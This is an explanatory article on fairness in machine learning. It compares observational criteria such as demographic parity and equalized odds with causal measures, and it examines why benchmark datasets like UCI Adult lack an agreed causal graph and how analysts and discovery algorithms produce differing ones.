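# Comparing fairness methods when datasets have no agreed causal graph

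## What a causal graph adds to a fairness measure

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether predictions about people differ between groups in ways they should not. Lenders, courts and employers use such predictions when deciding who gets a loan, bail or an interview. Researchers have proposed many measures of these differences and many methods for training models to reduce them. Observational methods use only the data, while causal methods also need assumptions about what influences what, usually drawn as a diagram called a causal graph. Researchers test both kinds of method on the same few public datasets, whose publishers supplied no causal graph, so anyone comparing the two kinds has to supply one.

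The definitions in this section use one example. A dataset lists adults with their sex, education (degree or no degree), occupation (manager or not) and income (above or below some line), and a model predicts income from the rest. UCI Adult, an extract from the US census and one of the most used datasets in the field, has roughly this structure. Sex is the sensitive attribute, the group characteristic for which an analyst assesses fairness. We write A for sex, with 0 for women and 1 for men, E for education, O for occupation, Y for recorded income and Ŷ for the model's prediction. In our invented data, 20% of the women and 35% of the men have incomes above the line.

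### Measures that need only data and predictions

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable outcomes or predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

If Y replaces Ŷ, the formula measures the gap in the data rather than in the model's predictions. In the example, that gap is 15 percentage points. A model satisfies demographic parity when the gap in its predictions is zero.

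Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalized odds. It requires the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute once the true outcome is fixed:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires the model to identify the same share of women as of men among people with high incomes, and to wrongly predict high incomes for the same share of each among people with low incomes. A model that predicted every income correctly would satisfy equalized odds but still have a demographic parity gap of 15 points. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of equalized odds, since demographic parity would rule out the perfect predictor. They add that demographic parity permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other,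 as long as the acceptance rates match. Their argument has less force if the recorded outcomes result from discrimination, because predicting them perfectly is then not obviously fair.

Both are observational measures, so anyone with the columns A, Y and Ŷ can calculate them. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) points out that such criteria measure a disparity without a full account of how it arose, so they cannot show whether it reflects discrimination, earlier disadvantage, measurement error or legitimate qualification.

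*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example modelled on the dispute over admissions at Berkeley, in which men's admission rate is 14 percentage points higher than women's. In one model of the university, admissions staff ignore gender, but 70% of men apply to science departments, compared with 50% of women. Applying to science raises the chance of admission by 70 points, which produces the 14-point gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In a second model, department has no effect on admission, and being a man directly adds 14 points. The parity gap is the same in both models, although a court would treat the two universities very differently.

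### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. A plausible graph for the income example has arrows from sex to education, occupation and income, from education to occupation and income, and from occupation to income. An arrow means only that a direct influence is possible. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the stronger assumptions are the missing arrows, since each one rules out a direct influence.

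A structural causal model is a causal graph together with an equation and a noise term for each variable. The noise stands for everything about a person that the other variables leave out. Here is an invented model that fits the 20% and the 35%:

- E = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.2A
- O = 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.5E
- Y = 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.05A + 0.2E + 0.3O

The noise for each variable is a random number between 0 and 1, and the variable equals 1 when that number is below the stated probability.

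Education and occupation are mediators in this model, because the sensitive attribute influences them and they influence the outcome. A confounder influences both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. Few things influence a person's sex, so the income example has no natural confounder, but other cases do.

The intervention do(A = a) means replacing the equation for A with the constant a and leaving every other equation unchanged. This deletes the arrows into A on the graph. Nobody proposes to carry out this intervention on people's sex or race, and some critics doubt that such attributes can be causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues answer in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that the intervention is shorthand for several more specific changes. An experimenter can make some of these changes, for instance by randomizing the names on job applications.

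Intervening on A is different from looking up people who happen to have A = a, and a confounder makes the difference visible. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire. The sensitive attribute is whether a teacher's class was weak or strong at the start of the year. The school's location, C, influences both the class and the decision. In their numbers, the system fires 5.8% of the teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones, so the parity gap is zero. But if C is the only confounder, then

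P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) P(C = c)

and this comes to 13% if every teacher had a weak class and about 4.4% if every teacher had a strong one. The zero gap hid a large effect, because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods, where the system punishes weak classes hard, had weak classes. All of this hangs on the direction of one arrow. If location were a consequence of the class's level, the total effect would equal the gap, which is zero.

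### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect is the causal counterpart of the parity gap:

TE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))

To split it, write W for the mediators, W(a) for the values they would take under do(A = a), and Y(a, W(a′)) for the outcome when income responds to sex as a while education and occupation respond to sex as a′. Then the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are

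NDE = P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, W(0)) = 1)

NIE = P(Y(0, W(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, W(0)) = 1)

The direct effect is the change in income from being a man in the eyes of the employer while keeping the education and occupation one would have had as a woman. In the invented model it is 25% − 20%, or 5 points. The indirect effect comes from keeping the employer's view fixed and giving women the education and occupation they would have had as men, which takes the rate from 20% to 30%, or 10 points. Together they make up the total effect of 15. They add up so neatly because no equation in the model contains a product of variables; if a degree paid off more for men than for women, the two parts would generally not sum to the whole. (Some authors define the indirect effect for the reverse change, from 1 to 0, and subtract it, which restores an exact sum.)

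No one ever observes Y(1, W(0)). What makes it computable is the graph. If no confounder, recorded or hidden, disturbs the relations among sex, the mediators and income, then

NDE = Σ_w [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, W = w) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, W = w)] P(W = w | A = 0)

and every term on the right is an ordinary frequency in the data. The formula is only as good as the assumption in front of it. These are causal measures in the sense that matters for the rest of the comparison: nobody can calculate them until someone has added causal assumptions, and the same definitions apply to a model's predictions with Ŷ in place of Y.

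Causal measures such as the natural direct effect are averages, so opposite effects in different groups can cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a firm in which young women are 20 percentage points less likely to get a job than young men, while older men are 20 points less likely than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the natural direct effect is zero.

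### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each person rather than for the average. Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same had the sensitive attribute been different. Formally, with X for a person's other recorded attributes and U for the noise, for every prediction y and every alternative value a′:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

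Both sides condition on the same real person. Only the subscript changes.

Checking counterfactual fairness takes three steps: inferring the person's noise from their recorded data (abduction), changing the attribute (action), and recomputing everything downstream of it (prediction). *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. The paper's causal model sets income, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5 + 0.2N + noise, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his noise is 0.2. Changing N to 0 and keeping the noise lowers his income to 0.7. The fraud model is counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives the same score to Bob the local, with an income of 0.9, and Bob the immigrant, with 0.7.

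With yes-or-no variables, the first step only narrows the noise to a range. In the income model, a woman without a degree has education noise between 0.2 and 1. As a man, she would have a degree if that noise were below 0.4, which has a one in four chance.

That figure depends on more than the graph. Suppose the equation gave men a degree when the noise was above 0.6 instead of below 0.4. The share of men with degrees would still be 40%, and any experiment would give the same result as before, but the woman's chance of having had a degree as a man would now be one in two. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, including experimental data, and that what remains after testing is conjecture. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires stronger assumptions than the total effect does, usually supplied by a full structural causal model.

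### Why the data cannot choose the graph

A large dataset cannot always settle which causal graph is correct, because different graphs can imply the same conditional independences. Suppose sex (A) influences occupation (B) and occupation influences income (C), with no other link, so the graph is A → B → C. Then among people with the same occupation, sex carries no further information about income, which means A and C are independent given B. The graphs A ← B ← C and A ← B → C imply exactly the same independence. These three graphs form an equivalence class, the set of all causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences, and more rows of data will not distinguish between them. Data can exclude some other graphs. For example, A → B ← C makes A and C independent overall and, as a rule, dependent given B.

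Common sense rules out two of the three here, since a job does not determine a person's sex. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, and it is not always enough to identify a single graph. The graph in the income example joins every pair of variables, so it implies no independence, and all 24 orderings of the four variables fit any dataset equally well. Putting sex first and income last leaves two graphs, one in which education influences occupation and one in which occupation influences education, as when a firm pays for a manager's degree. The total, direct and indirect effects above are the same in both, because education and occupation lie between sex and income either way. The choice of graph matters when someone regards education as a legitimate ground for higher pay and occupation as a suspect one, and needs to know how much of the effect runs through each.

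Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios that no observational measure can distinguish. In the first, the most accurate credit score uses the applicant's group or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, the most accurate score is a measure of wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines repayment. Only the first looks like profiling, but the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is identical in both. Adding the features to the data does not help unless someone specifies what they mean or how they cause one another.

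### Two methods and one question

Hardt and colleagues proposed an observational method along with their criterion. Its inputs are a trained model's predictions, the sensitive attribute and the recorded outcomes. For each combination of group and original prediction, the method sets a probability of a final "yes". With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, there are four probabilities. The method chooses the four that lose the least accuracy while giving both groups the same true and false positive rates. It doesn't use the features or retrain the model.

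The causal method of Kusner and colleagues takes the dataset and a structural causal model. It infers each person's noise and trains a predictor on the noise and any variables the sensitive attribute does not influence. The income example has no such variables, so the predictor can use only the noise. Kusner and colleagues tried the method on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes. An ordinary model with all the features had a root-mean-square error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. One fair predictor, built on an inferred "knowledge" variable, had an error of 0.929. Another, which used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict, had an error of 0.918. The fair predictors were only modestly less accurate, but the evidence that the ordinary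 models were unfair came from counterfactual students generated with the same causal model used to build the "knowledge" predictor.

Causal methods can define "fair" differently, and these definitions can reduce accuracy by different amounts. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, work through a linear case in which sex X influences education W, as W = βX + noise, and income is αX + γW + noise. Removing the direct effect from the prediction adds α²/2 to the mean squared error. If the indirect effect is removed as well, a linear predictor cannot use education at all. Counterfactual fairness is less strict here because it allows the predictor to use W − βX, the part of education that sex does not explain. Compared with ignoring education, this lowers the error by γ² times the variance of the education noise. The resulting predictor's direct and indirect effects cancel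 exactly, but an evaluator who scores each path separately would count two violations.

Suppose an evaluator compares an observational fairness method with a causal one on a public dataset such as UCI Adult, to find which is fairer and how much accuracy each loses. Held-out rows are enough to measure the loss of accuracy, if one accepts the recorded incomes as the standard, and to compute the parity gap and equalized-odds differences for both methods. But the observational method was designed to do well on fairness measures of this kind, and the causal method was designed for a different kind. Scoring both methods on total effect or counterfactual fairness requires a causal graph and often the equations too. The causal method has already used one graph to make its predictions, but the dataset does not include a graph, and the scores can change with the one the evaluator chooses.

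## Check what the dataset says about causes

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *Adult* (1996) has no causal graph, and no dates from which a reader could work out the order of events in a person's life. It lists 48,842 records and 14 attributes: age, sex, race, country of origin, marital status, relationship, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses, a survey weight, and education twice, as a label and as a number. It also gives each attribute's type and possible values, the rules for choosing records, and the task, which is to predict whether a person's income is over $50,000 a year.

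### Where the datasets came from

Barry Becker extracted the records from 1994 US census data, and he and Ronny Kohavi, then working on data mining at Silicon Graphics, donated them to the repository in 1996. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose as testing learning algorithms on socially relevant data. The University of Toronto's copy of the original notes, *The Adult dataset*, names a paper by Kohavi on making a simple kind of classifier more accurate. That work did not need a causal graph, since marital status, for example, helps predict income whether marriage raises people's incomes or people with higher incomes are more likely to marry. Fairness researchers began using the dataset in about 2009, partly because it has columns for sex and race.

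The COMPAS dataset is named after Northpointe's risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset to audit the tool for racial bias. It covers defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica used names and dates of birth to match the sheriff's jail records and scores with criminal records from the county clerk's website. The outcome is whether a jail booked the defendant for a new offence within two years.

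The sources of the COMPAS dataset are fairly clear, but gaps in the data make it hard to draw a causal graph. Fabris and colleagues note that the data do not clearly show whether a defendant was in custody or free before trial, which affects the chance of a new arrest. According to Northpointe, the dataset also lacks several risk factors that the COMPAS tool uses. The outcome is a new arrest rather than a new crime, so policing influences it, but the dataset has no column for policing.

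German Credit was created to study computer-assisted credit decisions and describes people who received loans from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. In 2019, Ulrike Grömping identified wrong codes in the documentation that most researchers have used. One value of the attribute that combines sex and marital status covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. Many fairness papers have used sex as the sensitive attribute, but it can't be recovered from the data. The dataset therefore has no usable column for sex in a causal graph with an arrow from sex to creditworthiness.

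Despite these problems, researchers use the three datasets more than any others. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while over 100 others appeared only once. *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, 2026) reviews 29 papers on causal and statistical fairness. Going by its table, 13 used Adult, including nine of the 18 classed as purely causal. None of those 18 used German Credit.

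Neither survey records causal structure. For each dataset, Fabris and colleagues list details such as its purpose, features, sensitive attributes, labelling procedure and the fairness tasks researchers have tried on it. For each paper, Criscuolo and colleagues list the type of fairness measure, kind of analysis, main findings, field of application, datasets and mitigation method. Their table shows that nine causal papers used Adult, but not whether any two of them used the same graph.

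### Obstacles to a graph for Adult

Adult records each person once, in a survey from March 1994. Suppose an analyst wants to draw an arrow between marital status and income. Marriage may change how much people work and earn, and income may change their chances of marrying or staying married. Both could be true of the same person at different times, but a causal graph cannot contain a loop, so the analyst has to choose one direction or leave the arrow out. With yearly records, the analyst could draw an arrow from income in one year to marital status in the next, and another from marital status to later income.

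Some likely causes have no column in the dataset. Zanna and colleagues list discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education among the things Adult leaves out. Leaving out family wealth can distort comparisons between men and women with the same education. If most families paid for their sons to go to college but only rich families paid for their daughters, female graduates would come from richer families than male graduates, on average. If family wealth also helped people get well-paid jobs, comparing male and female graduates would understate any pay penalty for being a woman. The formula for the natural direct effect relies on such comparisons, and it is valid only if no hidden confounder links education and income.

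Experiments can sometimes settle causal questions that survey data leave open. Researchers could test whether training affects income by offering it to a random half of a group, but they cannot assign sex or race at random. There is still less doubt about the direction of the arrows for sex, because nothing else in Adult could plausibly have determined it. Race is harder because ancestry influences both race and country of origin, and Adult has no column for ancestry. An analyst must decide whether to connect the two columns directly, and in which direction, or to add a hidden common cause.

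Becker's rules for choosing records also distort the association between sex and income. He kept only people over 16 who had an income above $100 and worked at least some hours a week, and both sex and earning prospects influence whether someone works any hours. Suppose that, if everyone had paid work, 20 of 100 women and 35 of 100 men would have high incomes, a gap of 15 percentage points. If 20 of the 80 women without high incomes stay at home because childcare would cost more than they could earn, they don't appear in the data. The share of women in the data with high incomes is then 20 out of 80, or 25%, and the gap falls to 10 points without any change in what employers pay. German Credit has a similar problem because it includes only people whose applications the bank accepted.

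Some columns overlap by definition. The values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", so the column often reveals both sex and marital status. An arrow from sex to relationship would treat the meaning of the word "husband" as a causal effect. The overlap also makes some causal questions hard to interpret. If relationship is a mediator, calculating the natural direct effect of sex requires considering men whose recorded relationship is "wife". An analyst can drop the column, but would lose its information about households, such as whether an adult lives with their parents.

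### Can sex or race be a cause?

Researchers also disagree about whether the sensitive attribute belongs in a causal graph. *Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) reconstructs the argument by the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin that race is not a cause. In this reconstruction, the effect of a cause on a person is the difference between the person's outcome with the cause and without it. Race is a necessary property of a person, so there is no fact about what would have happened to that person with a different race. The effect of race is therefore undefined, and something with an undefined effect is not a cause.

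Marcellesi rejects two of the premises. Holland himself thought that primary school results have no defined effect in this sense, but they clearly influence which secondary school a child attends, so the definition must miss some causes. The other premise, that race is a necessary property, depends on a rule that a cause must be something an experimenter could assign, at least in principle. Marcellesi describes an experiment that would assign race by randomly altering embryos' genes and swapping the embryos between mothers. It would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but it breaks no law of nature or logic.

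Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that this is the wrong experiment for most questions about discrimination. If a woman who was refused a job last week had lived her whole life as a person of another race, she might never have applied, so imagining that life doesn't show whether she was refused because of her race. In the Adult dataset, though, the total effect of sex or race on income is close to the effect of a whole-life change, since it includes effects through schooling and occupation.

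Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make an objection that would stand even if such experiments were possible. A structural causal model assumes modularity, which means that each equation can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex does not work this way, and compare it to being Catholic. The Pope's role in the Church is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it makes little sense to delete an arrow from "Catholic" to "believes in papal infallibility" and assume that "Catholic" still means the same thing.

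In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is also part of what sex means as a social status. They add that if sex were only a bodily trait, like attached earlobes, rejecting an applicant because of it might be irrational or unkind, but it would not be the distinct wrong of discrimination. If they are right, the split into direct and indirect effects fails for Adult, because the natural direct effect changes a person's sex while keeping their occupation the same, and typical occupations may be part of what sex is.

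Weinberger defends causal tests by pointing to experiments that already work. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés with randomly assigned names that were stereotypically Black or white, and the names affected the number of callbacks. The experiment changed a signal of race, not race itself. The result is informative because employers take the name as a sign of race, which Weinberger argues is compatible with race being socially constructed. This is a good defence of experiments in which somebody reads a signal and makes a decision. It is weaker for the Adult dataset, where income results from many decisions by teachers, employers and relatives over many years, and there is no single signal to change.

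In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) concedes more to the critics. He argues that claims such as "race causes poverty" often leave unclear what change to imagine, and that they violate modularity. He would instead study the specific economic and social mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage, and he still considers causal analysis central to that work. *Causal agnosticism about race* proposes withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causation. Woodward's proposal seems the most useful of these for fairness research, but Adult has few columns that describe such mechanisms.

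An evaluator can still test a model trained on the Adult dataset by changing the entry for sex and checking whether the prediction changes, which doesn't require agreement on what sex is. But this tests only the model's direct use of that column. The evaluator needed the causal graph to account for any influence of sex on education or occupation, and this test leaves that out.

### Facts, meanings and acceptable paths

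Two analysts with different graphs for Adult may disagree about facts. One may think that marriage raises men's earnings, and the other that men with high earnings are more likely to marry. Data that followed the same people for years would help settle this.

Analysts may also mean different things by the same column. "Sex" could refer to a person's body, to how other people treat them, or to a social position that includes typical jobs and duties. "Education" could refer to what someone has learned or to which schools were open to them. The analysts would have to agree on a definition before they could ask what influences what, and more records would not settle the definition.

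Or they may accept the same graph and the same numbers but disagree about which paths are acceptable. Suppose both believe that women work fewer paid hours because they do more of the care at home, and that fewer hours lead to lower incomes. One considers hours a fair reason for a difference in income, while the other considers the division of care part of the injustice. They can't resolve this disagreement with any dataset, but reporting the effect through hours separately from the effect through other paths would let each apply their own standard.

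A finished graph may not show whether the disagreement behind it is empirical or moral. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that researchers may redraw a mediator as a confounder, or declare a path unfair, based on both empirical and moral views. If an analyst leaves out the arrow from sex to weekly hours, a reader cannot tell whether the analyst doubts that sex influences hours or merely thinks the influence is acceptable. Zanna and colleagues note that education, occupation, type of employer, relationship and marital status, which are most of the plausible mediators in Adult, can have different causal or moral interpretations.

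### What the replacement for Adult repaired

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, tried to fix several of Adult's faults. They first identified the exact source of the data, since "1994 Census database" could refer to several products. The source was the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. By comparing Adult with more than 400 candidate variables, they rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 records and exact incomes in dollars.

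The exact incomes showed how much results on Adult depend on the $50,000 threshold. In 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% for women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to about $25,000, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near $50,000. So the threshold that Adult's creators chose for their own purposes can change even a comparison that uses no causal measures.

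Ding and colleagues then built new datasets from the American Community Survey, a larger, mandatory census survey. The five prediction tasks cover income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting, with data for every state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. The national income dataset for 2018 has about 1.66 million records. Users can choose other income thresholds. The documentation describes how the Census Bureau collected the data and how Ding and colleagues processed them.

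"Retiring Adult" describes its datasets as interesting test cases for causal inference methods, but it does not explore those methods or supply a causal graph. Several of the Adult dataset's obstacles to causal analysis remain. The income task still includes only people with some working hours and an income of at least $100. Each year's survey draws a new sample, so five years of data do not follow anyone from school to work.

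Other replacements are hard to find. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, report an emerging consensus that researchers should avoid Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as benchmarks unless they can justify using them. They searched a catalogue of over 200 datasets for open, reasonably recent European data about people, and only one met all their criteria. It covers pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. The team found little bias by sex, and also compared pupils of 18 or over with younger ones to test for bias by age. But most of the older pupils were older because they had failed before. Past failure probably affects exam results too, which makes it a confounder, so a gap between the age groups need not be an effect of age.

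## Choose a graph, and see which others were possible

An evaluator who stays with the Adult dataset needs a causal graph. They can draw one from general knowledge, compute one from the data, ask a language model for one, or use a coarse diagram that leaves most arrows unspecified. Researchers have tried all of these, and the resulting graphs differ on points that matter for fairness, such as whether sex directly influences marital status.

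### Graphs that analysts drew

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) drew a graph for Adult so they could remove part of gender's influence from income predictions. In their graph, gender influences marital status, and marital status influences education. All three influence occupation, weekly hours and type of employer, and all of these variables influence income. Age and nationality come first in the causal order. The graph also has two hidden common causes, one of marital status and income, the other of education and the job variables.

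*IncomeSCM* (Johansson, 2024) bases a simulator on a graph of the same dataset. Johansson calls the earlier graph very similar to his own, except that his arrow runs from education to marital status, but his full list of arrows contains further differences.

| | Nabi and Shpitser | Johansson |
|---|---|---|
| Education and marital status | Marital status influences education | Education influences marital status |
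| Type of employer and marital status | Marital status influences type of employer | Type of employer influences marital status |
| Sex and marital status | Direct arrow | No direct arrow |
| Type of employer, occupation and hours | No arrows among them | Employer influences occupation, and both influence hours |
| Hidden common causes | Two | None |

The direction of the arrow between education and marriage is a matter of judgement in both papers. Some people leave school because they marry, and others marry after they graduate, so either direction is defensible.

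The missing arrow from sex to marital status has a larger effect on a fairness analysis. Nabi and Shpitser count as discrimination both the direct effect of sex on income and every path that begins with sex influencing marital status. In their fitted model, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status were what they would have been for a man. Johansson's graph has no such paths, so the same definition would cover only the direct effect.

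The data give some reason to include that arrow. The 30,162 complete records that Johansson used include 20,380 men and 9,782 women, but 12,463 husbands and only 1,406 wives. Differences in education and employer can hardly explain that gap. Wives make up 4.7% of these records but 13.5% of the data from Johansson's simulator, probably in part because the arrow is missing. However, about as many men as women are married in the general population, so the imbalance may come from the rules for inclusion in the dataset. In that case, Johansson's graph could be correct for Americans in general even though it is wrong for the people in Adult.

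Hidden common causes determine which effects an analyst can compute. If something unrecorded influences both marital status and income, the analyst can compute the combined effect of gender through the direct path and the marital-status paths, which is the quantity Nabi and Shpitser wanted, but not the direct effect alone. An analyst who considers the marital-status paths fair could therefore compute the effect they need with Johansson's graph, but not with Nabi and Shpitser's. That analyst might want to delete an arrow to get an answer, but Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier team for cutting paths out of a graph until the effect became computable, and call this "redefining success".

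The graph that Kusner and colleagues drew for their law students is probably the closest the field has to a shared standard. In it, race and sex influence college grades, admission test scores and first-year law grades, and a hidden "knowledge" variable influences all three. Other researchers have reused this graph, which makes their results easier to compare but is not evidence that its arrows are correct. Kusner and colleagues also fitted a version without the knowledge variable, in which each score has its own noise term. Both versions leave out the effect of admission. Law schools choose students partly by college grades and test scores, so an admitted student with poor grades is likely to have done well on the test.

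### How algorithms learn a graph

Causal discovery uses an algorithm to infer a graph, or a set of possible graphs, from the data. The PC algorithm relies on tests of independence. *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) describes it in two stages, which an invented dataset with age, sex, weekly hours and income can illustrate. Age and sex are unrelated, both influence hours, and only hours influence income.

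In the first stage, PC draws a line between every pair of variables, then removes the line between any two that are independent, either overall or among people with the same values of other variables. It removes the line between age and sex because they are independent overall. It removes the lines from age and sex to income because neither adds information about income among people who work the same hours. The three remaining lines connect hours to age, sex and income.

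The second stage adds directions. Age and sex were independent without holding hours fixed, so hours must be their common effect, and PC draws an arrow from each of them to hours. The last line must run from hours to income, because if it pointed into hours, age and income would be independent overall, and they are not. Here PC recovers the whole graph, but without the column for sex it would find a line between age and hours and another between hours and income, and could not direct either.

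PC finds the right equivalence class if every test result is correct and no common cause is hidden. A wrong result can cause errors well beyond the pair tested, because the second stage uses the first stage's results to decide the direction of other lines. According to Cohausz and colleagues, methods like PC tend to miss more links than competing methods but add fewer false ones.

Greedy equivalence search, or GES, compares whole graphs by a score. It starts with no arrows, repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most, and then removes arrows for as long as that helps. It moves between equivalence classes, so some lines in its output may also lack a direction. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which can be written as

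log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of rows. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. With Adult's 48,842 rows, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 5.4 to be worth including. A greedy search can also stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better graph exists, and with limited data the best-scoring graph need not be the true one.

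Fast causal inference, or FCI, allows for hidden common causes. It begins much like PC, with some additional tests, but it can put a circle at the end of a line where the data do not determine the relation. In the small example, FCI would draw a complete arrow from hours to income. The line between sex and hours would have an arrowhead at hours and a circle at sex, meaning that hours do not influence sex, and that either sex influences hours or something hidden influences both. So FCI does not return a fully directed path from sex to income, even if one exists.

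### Three algorithms on Adult

Zanna and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI on the same columns of Adult and traced the paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and weekly hours. GES returned far fewer arrows, which included a direct path from sex to income but formed no directed path from race. In FCI's graph, the only fully directed path to income from any of the four attributes began at marital status. No attribute had a fully directed path to income in all three graphs.

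The GES graph shows only that one procedure, on these columns, found no path from race to income. Zanna and colleagues distinguish this from the much stronger claim that race does not affect income. A penalty on parameters could have contributed to the result, because race has five values in Adult and most of the people are white, so an arrow from race can add many parameters while improving the fit only a little.

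FCI's result for sex is also less informative than it looks. To complete an arrow out of a variable, FCI usually needs something that comes before that variable, as age and sex come before hours in the small example, and Adult has nothing that comes before sex. PC draws more paths partly because it assumes there are no hidden common causes, which is hard to believe when the dataset leaves out family wealth. PC's path from sex through relationship also exists partly because husbands are male by definition.

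Zanna and colleagues do not present the three graphs as equally credible, and did not calculate a fairness measure from any of them. Their example still shows that a paper cannot justify its graph just by naming a discovery algorithm, because another standard algorithm would have given a different graph.

### Adding what people know about time

Discovery algorithms can return implausible arrows. *D-BIAS* (2022) presents a tool that learns a graph from data and lets a user correct it. On the Adult dataset, the algorithm drew an arrow from marital status to gender. The researchers reversed it because causes come before effects. The corrected arrow lay on the two strongest paths from gender to income, so this manual change determined a large part of the fairness analysis.

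Cohausz and colleagues propose building in this kind of knowledge from the start by sorting variables into three tiers. Sensitive attributes come first, so nothing else can influence them. The outcome comes last, so it cannot influence anything. All other variables go in between. A score-based search never considers the arrows this order forbids. Their version of PC uses the tiers only to direct lines that are still undirected at the end, so a forbidden arrow drawn in an earlier step can remain.

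To test this, the team generated data from eight known graphs, with 500, 1,000 or 10,000 rows and 30 samples at each size. Hill climbing, a score-based search similar to GES, found 58% of the true arrows without tiers and 73% with them. Its false arrows fell from 38% to 19% of the number of true ones. PC gained less, with its share of true arrows rising from 54% to 55% and its false arrows falling from 33% to 22%. The same three researchers report in a later article, *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), that background knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate and improves fairness assessments.

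The 2024 test was favourable because its tiers were correct by construction. In the five graphs from a standard library, the team chose variables without causes as the sensitive attributes and a variable without effects as the outcome. Methods that accept background knowledge generally assume that it is correct. *Knowledge-Informed Local Causal Discovery of Optimal Adjustment Sets* (2026) calls this the standard assumption in the field and also adopts it. On a real dataset, a user who puts a variable in the wrong tier forces the algorithm to leave out a true arrow.

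For Adult, the tiers would put sex, race and age first and income last. That rules out an arrow from marital status to sex. It doesn't help settle the dispute between Nabi and Shpitser on one side and Johansson on the other, because education, marital status and the job variables are all in the middle tier, and Adult has no dates to order them by.

Analysts sometimes use judgement to direct the arrows in the middle of the graph. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) used the PC algorithm to find the links among education, occupation and income in the Adult dataset, then used domain knowledge to direct them. With an arrow from education to occupation, nearly all the difference in mean income between men and women came from men and women with the same education having different occupations. If the arrow ran the other way, the calculation would not include that component.

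Even a correct time order can lead to a false arrow when a common cause is hidden. Cohausz and colleagues imagine two university courses. The professor of the first discriminates against women, while the second course is fair. Motivation helps students pass both, but the dataset has no column for it. Women who passed the first course had to overcome more, so they are more motivated on average than the men who passed it, and they do better in the second.

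An algorithm that respects the time order and assumes no hidden causes can fit this pattern only by drawing a direct arrow from gender to the second course's result. That arrow would suggest that the course favours women, although it treats everyone alike. FCI with the same time order would correctly infer a hidden common cause of the two results.

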